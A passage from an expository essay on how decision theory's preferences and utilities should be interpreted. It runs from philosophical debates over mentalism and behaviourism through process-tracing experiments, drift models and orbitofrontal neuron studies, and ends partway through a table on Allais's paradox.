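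The argument depends on the words "best theories". Moscati objects that economists have no single best theory of choice, and that in one respectable line of research people follow simple rules and have no preferences. Dietrich and List's premises would imply that preferences are real if one theory is accepted and that heuristics are real if the other is, but they don't help anyone decide between the two. Friedman's followers can also appeal to the clause about independent reasons for doubt. Dietrich and List suspect that few economists would want to rely on doubts about their own best theories, but defenders of as-if models never claimed that the theory was true of anyone's mind.

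Dietrich and List's case is stronger where different motives lie behind the same choices. They take an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples produces both choices, since he picks medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other. He may be following a rule of politeness against taking the biggest, or he may want his hosts to think well of him. Both explanations fit his choices at the table, but he would give a different honest answer about his motive in each case, and would probably choose differently if nobody were looking. A behaviourist can use that further choice as evidence, but not the answer. Dietrich and List would use both, and they think there is a fact about the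 guest's motive even if neither is available.

Dietrich and List do not think economists should look for that fact by studying brains instead of minds. Suppose a cat appears in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. One could try to trace the nerve signals from its nose to its legs, or one could say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is simpler and easier to adapt. If the cat smells food in the living room, we expect it to go there, whereas nobody would know how to rework the neural account. Even if everything the cat believes depends on its brain, the best explanation of its behaviour need not mention neurons. Dietrich and List accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of missing this distinction and mistaking a reasonable case for a "brainless economics", which leaves out neurons, for a case for a mindless one, which also leaves out beliefs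 and desires.

### Hausman's evaluations and Thoma's coffee

The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposed in 2012 that a preference is a particular kind of mental state, a total comparative evaluation. Such an evaluation is closer to a judgement than to a craving. Someone who prefers one option to another thinks it is better, taking into account everything they consider relevant, including their moral commitments and the likely consequences.

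Moscati reports two reasons that Hausman and others give for not identifying preferences with choices. First, choices also depend on beliefs, so different preferences can lead to the same choice. If Franz stays in his office, he may have lost his taste for coffee, or he may still want coffee but think Starbucks is shut. Second, game theorists need preferences between outcomes that no player can choose. In the price war described earlier, each firm would rather that both kept prices high than that both cut them, but it can't choose either outcome because it controls only its own price.

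A person with a complete set of such evaluations would have compared every option she might ever face. Hausman himself calls this a "remarkable intellectual achievement". Erik Angner, another philosopher of economics, objects that economists' practice gives little sign that they mean anything so demanding. He thinks they treat preferences more like simple desires.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, raises a different objection, which applies to mentalists generally. Most mentalists want decision theory to explain people's actions as we do every day, by what they want and believe. Thoma thinks a behavioural reading serves this purpose better.

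In her example, she chooses coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and didn't want to be jittery. If he tries to build a decision-theoretic model with the outcomes "coffee" and "tea", it fails, because she seems to prefer each to the other. To get a consistent ranking, he has to describe the outcomes in much more detail, such as coffee on a day with an important meeting, when she isn't late and there is enough milk left. The model then contains only preferences between these detailed outcomes, not the broad attitudes, such as liking coffee, that the everyday explanation mentions.

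A mentalist must therefore say that Thoma has a mental attitude to each detailed outcome, which is often hard to believe. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep, thinks of coffee and makes some. She has never considered coffee-with-no-meeting-and-enough-milk. Her choices may still be consistent, since on the day of a meeting she would have stopped and thought again. They may also be reasonable. She makes the coffee intentionally and for a reason, and if her liking for the taste outweighs her other concerns, she does what best serves her desires. A behaviourist can still apply the theory to her, but Hausman cannot, because he identifies her preferences with a settled overall ranking that she does not have.

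A detailed preference wouldn't explain much either, even if she had one. Thoma imagines asking a child why she swapped one picture card for another and being told "because I preferred it". The child would seem to be mocking us, because we wanted to know what she liked about the card, perhaps that it was prettier or completed a set. We can often find this out from a pattern of choices, by seeing which features the chosen options share. A mentalist might say that a pattern of real preferences would be a safer guide. Thoma answers that preferences and choices differ only when someone acts against her preferences, and in that case the preference doesn't explain what she did.

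Thoma does not deny that people have desires and beliefs, or that these cause their choices. She could agree with Dietrich and List that the dinner guest took the smaller apple out of politeness. They disagree about whether the preference relation in a model describes a mental state or is only a tool for discovering one.

Thoma is less convincing when she argues that weighing reasons might as well end directly in a choice, without an evaluation in between. That is plausible for choosing a coffee. But someone who spends a weekend comparing two job offers may reach a conclusion on Sunday, tell her partner that day, and not sign a contract until Tuesday. Her conclusion explains both what she tells her partner and which contract she signs. Thoma accepts that the mentalist reading suits choices made after thorough deliberation, but she thinks these are too special a class to matter much for describing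 and predicting behaviour in general. She may be right, but these choices matter a good deal to anyone who wants to know how people reason.

### Explaining choices and justifying them

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that how we should interpret the theory depends on what we use it for. He thinks mentalism is preferable for describing how people choose, but that we cannot do without behaviourism if we want to say how they ought to choose.

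Dietrich and List also defend the descriptive half of this verdict. The usual argument for it is that a summary cannot explain what it summarises. If "Franz prefers coffee" only means that he picks coffee when he can, it doesn't explain why he picked it this morning. Thoma would reply that Franz picked it because he likes the taste, and that this attitude isn't one of the preferences in the model.

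The normative half is more surprising, since one might expect advice about what to do to concern a person's actual desires. It is also hard to justify advising people to maximise *expected* utility rather than, say, to give extra weight to the worst that could happen. The classic justification is that preferences ought to obey the axioms, and anyone whose preferences obey them maximises the expectation of some utility function. If utilities are only a summary of preferences, this justification is complete, because maximising expected utility is the same thing as obeying the axioms.

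If utilities exist independently of preferences, the axioms no longer justify maximising expected utility. In the earlier case, the person who hates suspense is indifferent between $25 and a coin toss for $100, although she enjoys $100 four times as much as $25. If $25 gives her 1 unit of enjoyment, the toss gives her an expected 2, so she fails to maximise expected enjoyment. Yet all her preferences can satisfy the axioms. The theorem then guarantees that she maximises the expectation of some function, but the function need not measure anything she feels. A mentalist who takes her enjoyment to be her real utility, and who thinks she ought to take the toss, needs an argument beyond the axioms.

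Meacham and Weisberg (2011) give a more extreme case in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Jones has a glass of old single malt in front of him, and drinking it has the highest expected utility given his real desires, but he pours it down the sink. If this choice and his other preferences together satisfy the axioms, a theorist can still represent him as a puritan who maximises expected utility. Anyone who thinks he has made a mistake must be comparing his behaviour with what he really wants.

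Behaviourism preserves the justification by weakening the rule. The weaker rule requires Jones's preferences to fit together, but it never requires him to drink the whisky. Meacham and Weisberg add that the theorem contributes nothing to this weaker rule. Saying that people should choose as if they maximised expected utility amounts to saying that they should obey the axioms, which the argument already assumed.

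They favour a more modest approach, in which philosophers defend the rule about real utilities as they would a claim in ethics, by weighing its advantages and drawbacks and testing it against cases. If this can succeed, a normative theory could do without behaviourism. Okasha's verdict is therefore most secure for those who want the axioms to provide the whole justification.

### What a fan's bets leave open

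Another difficulty for mentalists is that the same choices may fit several quite different accounts of what someone believes and wants. A utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, and choices can also leave the person's probabilities uncertain.

Suppose a football fan thinks her team has a 2/3 chance of winning a match that cannot end in a draw. A dollar is worth 3/4 of a unit of utility to her if the team wins, because she will already be celebrating, and 3/2 units if it loses, because she will need consoling. She is therefore indifferent between receiving $10 if the team wins and $10 if it loses. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth one unit to her either way will conclude from this indifference that she gives her team a 1/2 chance of winning.

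| Bet | Observer's account | Her actual attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| $10 if her team wins | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 |
| $10 if her team loses | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 1/3 × 15 = 5 |
| $12 if her team wins | 1/2 × 12 = 6 | 2/3 × 9 = 6 |
| $8 whatever happens | 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 8 = 8 | 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 12 = 8 |

The two accounts give every bet the same expected utility, so they rank the bets the same way, and no further bets on the match could distinguish between them. Her choices depend only on each probability multiplied by the corresponding utility. Raising the probability of a win from 1/2 to 2/3 changes nothing if the utilities after a win shrink to 3/4 of their size, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Likewise, the probability of a loss falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the utilities after a loss grow to 3/2 of their size, and 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2.

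Savage's method yields a single set of probabilities because he assumes, as the observer did, that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the standard theorems therefore misdescribe anyone for whom this is false, arguably most of us. Someone who inferred the fan's forecast from her bets would get 1/2, but she would say 2/3 if asked. A behaviourist who accepts only choices between bets as evidence has no basis for calling her answer correct.

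Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences that satisfy the axioms also fit degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Someone's confidence might run from 1, for what she thinks impossible, to 10, for what she is sure of. She gives heads 5.5 and tails 5.5, which add up to 11, but she gives only 10 to the coin landing one way or the other, so her numbers break the laws of probability. She might evaluate a bet by subtracting 1 from her confidence in each outcome, dividing by 9, multiplying by the outcome's utility and adding up the results. She would then choose exactly like someone who has ordinary probabilities and maximises expected utility, so we could not tell from her choices which of the two she is.

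One response is that the two descriptions differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, so there is nothing to find out. This seems right for the scale from 1 to 10. It is less plausible for a formula that Meacham and Weisberg use, which turns a probability p into 1/(1 − p) − 2. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become 0, 2 and 8. The step from 0.5 to 0.75 is larger than the step from 0.75 to 0.9, but it becomes much smaller after the conversion, and changing temperature scales never reverses the order of two steps in this way.

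Zynda accepts this consequence and proposes that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all the rival representations share. On this view, it can be a fact that she thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. You could choose almost instantly between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien. You might hesitate if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. A natural explanation is that your confidence in the two claims differs greatly in the first case and very little in the second. Their evidence is the time a choice takes, which a record of the choices alone would omit.

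### Can the theorems serve as a foundation?

Meacham and Weisberg argue more broadly against using representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser of expected utility, suffers a blow to the head. He wakes with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences have not changed. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A theorist who works from his preferences will wrongly attribute to him the same beliefs and desires as before.

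Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to add that the numbers derived from a person's preferences are the ones in her head. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this addition fails whether we treat it as a discovery or as a definition. As a claim about actual people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many shoppers will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Fear can also override belief, as when people who know that cockroaches are harmless leave the room to avoid one. If we restrict the claim to ideal people whose preferences obey every axiom, no evidence contradicts or supports it, because nobody has observed such people.

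If we instead define "utility" and "degree of belief" as the numbers the theorem yields, most people have neither, because their preferences violate the axioms. The few who have them maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so would be pointless.

### Beliefs as what an interpreter would find

If Lewis and Davidson were right, Holmes's strange condition may be impossible. They thought that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. An ideal interpreter would know every physical fact about a woman called Karla, including everything she does and would do, but at first nothing about her thoughts or what her words mean. On their view, if he can work out what she believes and wants using only principles that are part of our idea of a mind, then being interpretable in this way is all there is to her having those beliefs and desires.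 Lewis thought decision theory supplied the main principles, calling it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". The interpreter would infer Karla's preferences from her behaviour, then use a representation theorem to derive her probabilities and utilities.

This view is a form of mentalism because it treats Karla's beliefs as real, but it ties them closely to her behaviour. It would also supply the link that Meacham and Weisberg found missing, because if having beliefs consists in being representable in this way, the numbers must match her beliefs.

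Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that no existing theorem can do this job. Some theorems allow several incompatible accounts of Karla's beliefs. Others yield a single account only by requiring her preferences to meet conditions that no ordinary person's preferences meet, or by using facts about her mind that the interpreter is supposed to be discovering.

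Lewis and Davidson both relied on a theorem that Ethan Bolker had proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. Jeffrey gave each statement a probability and also a utility, which measures how welcome its truth would be, with zero for a statement that is bound to be true anyway. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider two statements: that it will snow in London in December 2020 and Karla will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen that month and she will have a successful career. Some illustrative figures show how the interpreter gets stuck:

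| Statement | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| London snow and success | probability 0.3, utility 1 | probability 0.6, utility 0.5 |
| Copenhagen snow and success | probability 0.4, utility 0.25 | probability 0.5, utility 0.2 |

The second interpretation comes from multiplying each probability in the first by one plus the corresponding utility, and dividing that utility by the same amount. As long as everything Karla considers has a utility above −1, both interpretations satisfy Jeffrey's theory and agree about all her preferences. But she thinks the Copenhagen statement is more likely than the London one under the first interpretation, and less likely under the second.

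The interpreter could settle the matter if Karla's preferences were unbounded, so that for anything she considered there was something she would like better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like this, and it would be odd if having beliefs required unbounded preferences. Ramsey's method of offering wagers would give more information, but Davidson rejected it for this purpose because the wagers have to be described in words Karla understands, and the interpreter doesn't yet know her language.

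Davidson compared the remaining freedom of interpretation to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. That comparison fails here, because changing the scale never changes which of two days is warmer. Lewis responded that if the principles leave real facts about a person undetermined, we have not yet found all the principles. He could also appeal to the principle that Karla's beliefs should be reasonable in light of her evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that to apply this principle, the interpreter must already know what Karla takes her evidence to be and how strongly she thinks it supports each conclusion.

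Their objection assumes there is a fact about which statement Karla thinks more likely. A strict behaviourist could deny this and say that the two interpretations summarise her preferences equally well. Lewis couldn't say the same without giving up his claim to describe what she really believes.

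## Do people calculate expected values when they choose?

If a person chooses by calculating expected utilities, as in the psychological reading of Bernoulli's version, there should be observable signs of the calculation. She will need to look at every probability and outcome, and she will combine those of one option before comparing it with another. The same change in probability should also matter more to her when the prize is bigger.

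Psychologists call the search for such traces process tracing. Most of their experiments use sums of money and test for expected value, the average of the sums weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility amounts to the same thing for someone whose utility rises in proportion to money, and researchers often treat the two as roughly the same when the stakes are low.

### Asking people, and watching where they look

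The cheapest method is to ask people to report their thoughts while they choose or immediately afterwards. *The role of process data in the development and testing* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011), a review of the field, describes the standard procedure for thinking aloud. Experimenters first train participants on unrelated problems, and they avoid asking them to explain their thoughts. But people can only report what they can put into words, and talking may change how they think.

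Information boards let researchers study choices without asking participants to talk. John Payne pioneered them in 1976, putting facts about each option on cards inside envelopes. In a computer version called Mouselab, participants open the cells of a table on a screen, and the program records which cells they open, in what order and for how long. Someone who calculates expected values should read an option's prize and its probability before moving to the other option. Someone who only wants the bigger prize should go straight from one prize to the other. The record doesn't show what participants do with a number once they have read it, and the layout of the table may influence how they search.

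Eye trackers record the direction of gaze hundreds of times a second, so participants don't have to open anything to see information. The data consist largely of fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot. But people notice some things from the corner of the eye, and they can look at one number while thinking about another. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, note that researchers are still examining the assumption that a fixation shows what someone is processing. They add that for most process-tracing methods, nobody has systematically studied how much the method distorts the decision process.

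Researchers usually apply these tools to gambles with stated probabilities. In a technique called active information search, participants instead get a bare description of a risky situation and have to ask for anything else they want to know. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues report that people often don't ask about probabilities, and look for ways to control the outcome. People who never learn the probabilities can't use them to calculate an expected value, although they may be using their own guesses.

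### Eighty students and forty choices

Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, gave 80 psychology students at Florida State University 40 choices between a sure sum and a risky one. Some choices were between gains and others between losses, and the probabilities of the risky outcomes ranged from 1% to 80%. The money was hypothetical. After each choice, the students said aloud exactly what they remembered thinking, in order.

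The as-if model fit the choices well, with expected value predicting 83% of the majority choices and, on average, 72% of an individual's choices. But only three students reported calculating or estimating expected values on nearly every trial. Across all the reports, the raters counted 198 remarks about calculating or estimating expected values, compared with 712 about the difference between the two largest sums and 950 about a probability being low.

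Students who did calculate sometimes made mistakes. One had to choose between losing $120 for certain and a 5% chance of losing $1,600. The student wavered between $30 and $300 as the gamble's expected loss and settled on $300. The correct figure is $80, so the mistake made the gamble look worse than the certain loss when it was actually better. Marr advised studying errors, and this one is informative because a student who had only noticed that 5% is a small chance could not have made it.

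Most students reported simpler thoughts. The table compares some reasons given by students with low and high scores on tests of working memory, skill with probabilities, or willingness to question a first impression.

| Choice | Expected value of the risk | A low scorer's reason | A high scorer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $80, or a 3% chance of $5,600 | $168 gain | 3% is hopeless | The chance is tiny, but $5,600 is a lot of money |
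| Gain $275, or a 20% chance of $900 | $180 gain | $900 is more money | 20% is unlikely, and it is only $900 against a certain $275 |
| Lose $275, or a 20% chance of losing $900 | $180 loss | $275 is the smaller loss | There is an 80% chance of losing nothing |

The high scorers' reasons favour the option with the better expected value each time, but none involves multiplying an amount by a probability. Instead, the high scorers consider the same facts from more than one side. Across the experiment, the quarter of students who most often chose in line with expected value voiced 1.78 simple considerations per choice, not counting expected-value calculations, compared with 0.94 for the quarter who did so least often. Students with higher test scores also chose better, but the number of considerations they voiced statistically accounted for this advantage.

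This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the extra considerations improved the choices. The students who voiced more of them also took longer, so perhaps greater effort led to both the talk and the good choices. The students gave their reports after choosing, so some may be later justifications. Cokely and Kelley also left seven people out of most of the analysis because more than half of their reports were of the "A is better" kind, so we don't know what those seven were thinking.

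Even the three regular calculators were averaging dollars, not utilities. To calculate expected utility, they would have had to decide what each sum was worth to them and multiply that value by the sum's probability, as Chooser A does with square roots. Many students remarked that a sum was a lot of money or hardly any, and those who did so more often tended to choose better. But they hardly ever used arithmetic to combine such a judgement with a probability.

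### Could the calculation be unconscious?

A defender of expected utility can reply that people do the calculation unconsciously. A fielder running to catch a ball could not describe the rule his movements follow, and people would likewise leave an unconscious calculation out of their verbal reports. The reply is reasonable, but it is testable only if the defender also says something about how the unconscious process works.

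In *An eye‐tracking study on information processing in risky decisions*, Glöckner and Herbold (2011) compared several such accounts. Their participants made 40 choices between pairs of gambles, each with two possible payoffs, while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. The choices fitted prospect theory, a rival to expected utility theory that also weights and adds values. The eye movements and decision times indicated that people used the information about both gambles, weighing good features against bad ones. These measurements did not fit the priority heuristic, in which people consider one reason at a time and stop as soon as one is decisive.

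The same measures also counted against deliberate calculation. Most fixations were short, which is more typical of quick, automatic processing than of mental arithmetic. People also took longer when the two gambles were nearly equal in value. Step-by-step calculation should take about as long either way, since working out 50% of $100 takes no longer when the alternative is worth $49 than when it is worth $10. Glöckner and Herbold concluded that people weigh the information at least partly by automatic processes.

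The inference from short fixations is less secure than the one from decision times. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nina Horstmann and others told some participants to deliberate and others to rely on intuition. The two groups' fixations did not differ in length, although the deliberators made more of them and checked the information more thoroughly. If deliberation doesn't reliably lengthen fixations, short ones are weak evidence against it. The evidence from decision times does not depend on how deliberation affects fixations.

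The reply is partly right, because people seem to weigh more than they can report, and some of this weighing seems automatic. But a process can weigh probabilities and payoffs without multiplying them, and one family of models describes how.

### A balance that drifts towards a choice

In evidence-accumulation models, a person compares options by thinking about their possible outcomes one after another and keeping a running balance of how each comparison feels. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed an influential model of this kind, decision field theory, in 1993. A stripped-down version works as follows:

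1. At each moment, the person's attention settles on one possible outcome of each option. Outcomes that are more probable come to mind more often.
2. The difference in utility between the two outcomes moves the balance towards the option that looks better at that moment.
3. Attention shifts to other outcomes, and the balance moves again.
4. When the balance reaches a threshold in either direction, the person chooses the option on that side.

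If B(t) is the balance at moment t, and x(t) and y(t) are the outcomes of the two options that the person has in mind, then:

B(t + 1) = B(t) + u(x(t)) − u(y(t))

Suppose someone with Chooser A's square-root utilities faces the earlier choice between $40 for sure and an 80% chance of $100. The sure sum is worth 6.32, and the gamble yields either 10 or 0. Each time she thinks of winning, the balance moves 3.68 towards the gamble. Each time she thinks of getting nothing, it moves 6.32 towards the sure sum. If her threshold is 10 in either direction, her decision might go like this:

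| Moment | Gamble outcome in mind | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | +3.68 | 3.68 |
| 2 | nothing | −6.32 | −2.64 |
| 3 | $100 | +3.68 | 1.04 |
| 4 | $100 | +3.68 | 4.72 |
| 5 | $100 | +3.68 | 8.40 |
| 6 | $100 | +3.68 | 12.08 |

At the sixth moment the balance passes 10, and she takes the gamble. Because she thinks of winning 80% of the time, the balance moves by an average of 0.8 × 3.68 − 0.2 × 6.32, or 1.68, per moment. This equals the difference between the expected utilities of the two options, 8 and 6.32. She never multiplies anything by 0.8, because each outcome changes the running balance whenever it comes to mind, and winning comes to mind more often.

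This process would also produce patterns that simple arithmetic would not. If the first two thoughts are both of getting nothing, the balance falls to −12.64 and she takes the $40, so the same person can choose differently on different days. A lower threshold makes choices faster and more erratic. At a threshold of 5, a single early thought of getting nothing decides the choice. Close choices also take longer. If the sure sum is $60, the average movement is only about 0.25, so the balance may move back and forth for some time before it reaches either threshold.

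In Marr's terms, someone who chooses in this way approximates the right function, but by a different procedure from calculating expected utilities. The approximation holds only while she thinks of each outcome in proportion to its probability. If she worries about getting nothing, and that outcome comes to mind 40% of the time instead of 20%, the average movement becomes 0.6 × 3.68 − 0.4 × 6.32, or −0.32. She now leans towards the $40, although her utilities have not changed.

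Eye-tracking results would therefore be evidence that people approximate expected utility in this way only if people's attention followed the probabilities. In Glöckner and Herbold's experiment, attention seemed to depend on more than the probabilities, because people looked particularly often at the most attractive outcome of the gamble they went on to choose. Looking at that outcome may have swayed their choice, or people may look longer at what they already favour.

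### Neurons that track the value of juice

Accumulation models take the utilities as given. If brains work with such quantities, some neurons should encode them, and neuroscientists have been looking for these neurons for more than twenty years. Much of this work focuses on the orbitofrontal cortex, which Camerer's team linked to ambiguity aversion.

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) briefly describes the usual design. A monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices while electrodes record single neurons. The experimenters infer the relative value of the juices from its choices. If it prefers one drop of grape to two of apple, and four of apple to one of grape, but splits its choices evenly between one of grape and three of apple, then a drop of grape is worth three of apple. They then compare the neurons' firing with these values. The firing of one group of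 neurons varies with the value of a particular juice on offer, a second group's with the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and a third group's with which juice it chooses.

The first group matters most here, because a chooser would need offer values before deciding. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad first described these cells in 2006. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), they reported that the cells' coding of a juice's value stays the same when the other juice on offer changes. This would help to explain why choices are usually transitive. If a juice's value doesn't depend on the alternatives, an animal that always picks the juice with the higher value can't choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

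Two other findings suggest that these signals are related to wanting. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes experiments in which orbitofrontal neurons responded to an odour associated with a juice, and responded less after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. Experimenters can also alter a monkey's choices by stimulating the region electrically, which *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) treats as evidence that offer values there are causally linked to choices. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) bases its model of the decision circuit on the same three groups of neurons, so the view is still current.

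The juice experiments don't test whether cells track expected utility if every offer is a guaranteed amount of juice. A cell that tracks an offer's value might be representing its utility, but there are no probabilities to weight that utility by. A cell that represented Chooser A's expected utilities would have to respond equally to $25 for sure, a 50% chance of $100 and a 62.5% chance of $64, all of which have an expected utility of 5 for A. Even equal responses would not show how the brain arrived at them, because the chooser in the earlier example who multiplies the prize by the square of its probability also values these three offers equally, at 25 each.

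### Can a brain choose without values?

Some neuroscientists doubt that these neurons represent values. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may make many choices without computing values, although it may be able to compute them when necessary. They define a value as a single number for how much an option is worth, which is on the same scale for every kind of good and does not depend on what else is available. They accept that the firing of many neurons correlates with values inferred from choices, but offer other explanations for the correlation.

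A neuron's firing can correlate with value without representing it. One reason is that anything that influences choice will also correlate with value. A better juice attracts more attention, arouses the animal more and makes it move more vigorously. Another reason is that a neuron might respond only to the identity of an offer. If an experiment uses just three juices, some neurons that distinguish between them will happen to fire most for the best and least for the worst, and others will do the reverse. Some orbitofrontal neurons do fire less for better offers, while most show no relation to value.

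Hayden and Niv also argue that the signals usually depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. A signal like this reflects the result of a comparison, so it can't be one of the values that the brain compared.

Defenders of the value code can point to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), which reports that offer-value cells adjust to the range of values available. Suppose a cell fires at most 20 times a second. If offers go up to two drops, ten spikes a second will stand for one drop, but if they go up to ten drops, the same rate will stand for five. Unless something corrected for this, choices would become biased whenever the range changed. In the experiments, changing the range did not alter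 the monkeys' preferences, so the decision circuit must make the correction somewhere. This answer preserves the idea of a value code, but the corrected values were inferred from the monkeys' choices rather than recorded.

To get stronger evidence, Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the signals add up as values should. A monkey would see two pictures that each stand for 0.1 ml of juice, in a combination it has never seen, and its neurons should respond as they do to a different picture that stands for 0.2 ml. In 2021 they knew of no one who had done this. It is a good test of whether the neurons do more than identify pictures. But a neuron that measured volume of juice would also pass, so the test would not establish a common scale for juice, food and leisure, let alone one that combined utility with probability.

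Their alternative is that the brain often learns directly what to do. In the actor-critic model, for example, a "critic" learns how much reward to expect in a situation, and an "actor" learns tendencies to perform particular actions. When an action turns out better than the critic expected, the tendency to perform it grows. Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that learns this way may end with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always presses the third lever, which is one of the two best choices, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first. The critic does use a value, but it is for the whole situation and not for each lever.

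Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and others in which people seem to have learned in this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of another two brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the better option in its original pair. Someone who compared the options' values on a fixed scale would not do this. However, someone who valued each option only relative to the other in its pair would make the same mistake, so the experiment counts more clearly against a fixed scale than against values of every kind.

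Learned tendencies also can't explain how someone chooses between gambles they have never seen before. A student reading for the first time about a 3% chance of $5,600 has no past rewards from it to rely on. For such choices, Hayden and Niv's case depends on simple rules like those Cokely and Kelley's students voiced.

### Is this the right part of the brain?

Researchers also dispute whether animals need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose at all. Stimulating a region can change behaviour even if the animal could choose without it, so to test this, researchers also damage the region or switch it off. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results as conflicting and notes that several other regions also contain value signals. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum write in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (2021) that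 animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes, including their value.

Null results of this kind are hard to interpret. Reviewers of an early version of *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* objected that the experimenters had not clearly shown that the inactivation worked. Even a convincing null result would not show that animals choose without computing values, because an animal that chose normally without its orbitofrontal cortex might be computing them elsewhere in the brain.

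### Sweetness against sweetness

In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) tested more directly whether neurons combine an option's attributes before comparing it with another option. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. Each drink appeared on a screen as two coloured bars, one for each attribute, so an eye tracker could show which attribute of which drink a monkey was looking at.

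The monkeys' eye movements suggested that they compared the drinks one attribute at a time. If they had been computing expected utilities, they would have combined each drink's sweetness with its probability and then compared the results. Instead, after looking at one drink's sweetness bar, they were more likely to look at the other drink's sweetness bar than at the same drink's probability bar. They also made more mistakes when the two drinks' bars for the same attribute used different codes, for instance when a tall bar meant "sweet" for one drink and "not sweet" for the other. Using different codes for the two bars within a drink did not increase mistakes.

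Recordings from 322 neurons agreed with the behaviour. When a monkey looked at an attribute of one drink, a typical responsive neuron fired more if that attribute was good and less if the same attribute of the other drink was good, as though it were subtracting one from the other. This pattern reversed when the monkey looked across to the other drink. Only about 10% of neurons at any time responded jointly to the sweetness and probability of the chosen drink, and almost none did so for the rejected drink. Perkins and Rich suggest that the joint signals, which came later in the choice, reflected the reward the monkey expected after deciding.

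They also report that a model that adds sweetness and probability fitted the choices better than one that multiplies them. This is weaker evidence against expected utility than it looks. Expected utility implies that a slightly better chance should matter more for a sweeter drink, but ranking drinks by probability times utility gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the two logarithms. An additive model can therefore fit an expected-utility maximiser's choices if the scales have the right shape. The multiplying model also coded the probabilities, which ran from 30% to 70%, as steps from 1 to 5, so it treated the best chance as five times the worst when it was only about 2.3 times as good.

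The evidence from gaze and neurons does not depend on the choice between these models, though the display may have influenced it. Showing two separate bars for each drink makes it easy to compare the drinks one attribute at a time, as the table in an information board might. In another recent experiment, which revealed attributes one at a time, neurons' responses suggested combined values when the first two attributes shown belonged to the same drink. Perkins and Rich also leave open what happens when two options have no attributes in common, such as an evening at the theatre and a new pair of shoes. A chooser might then need a single scale of value. Perkins and Rich think the evidence for comparing combined values is stronger in a neighbouring region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

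## Do the rival models of choice describe the process any better?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate expected-utility theory. In a common dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

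If we set the utility of nothing at zero, someone who takes the certain million must have u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). Her second choice implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices.

The conflict with the independence axiom is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each prize:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
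|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice, gamble | $1m | $5m | nothing |
| Second choice, 11% chance | nothing | $1m | $1m |
| Second choice, 10% chance | nothing | $5m | nothing |

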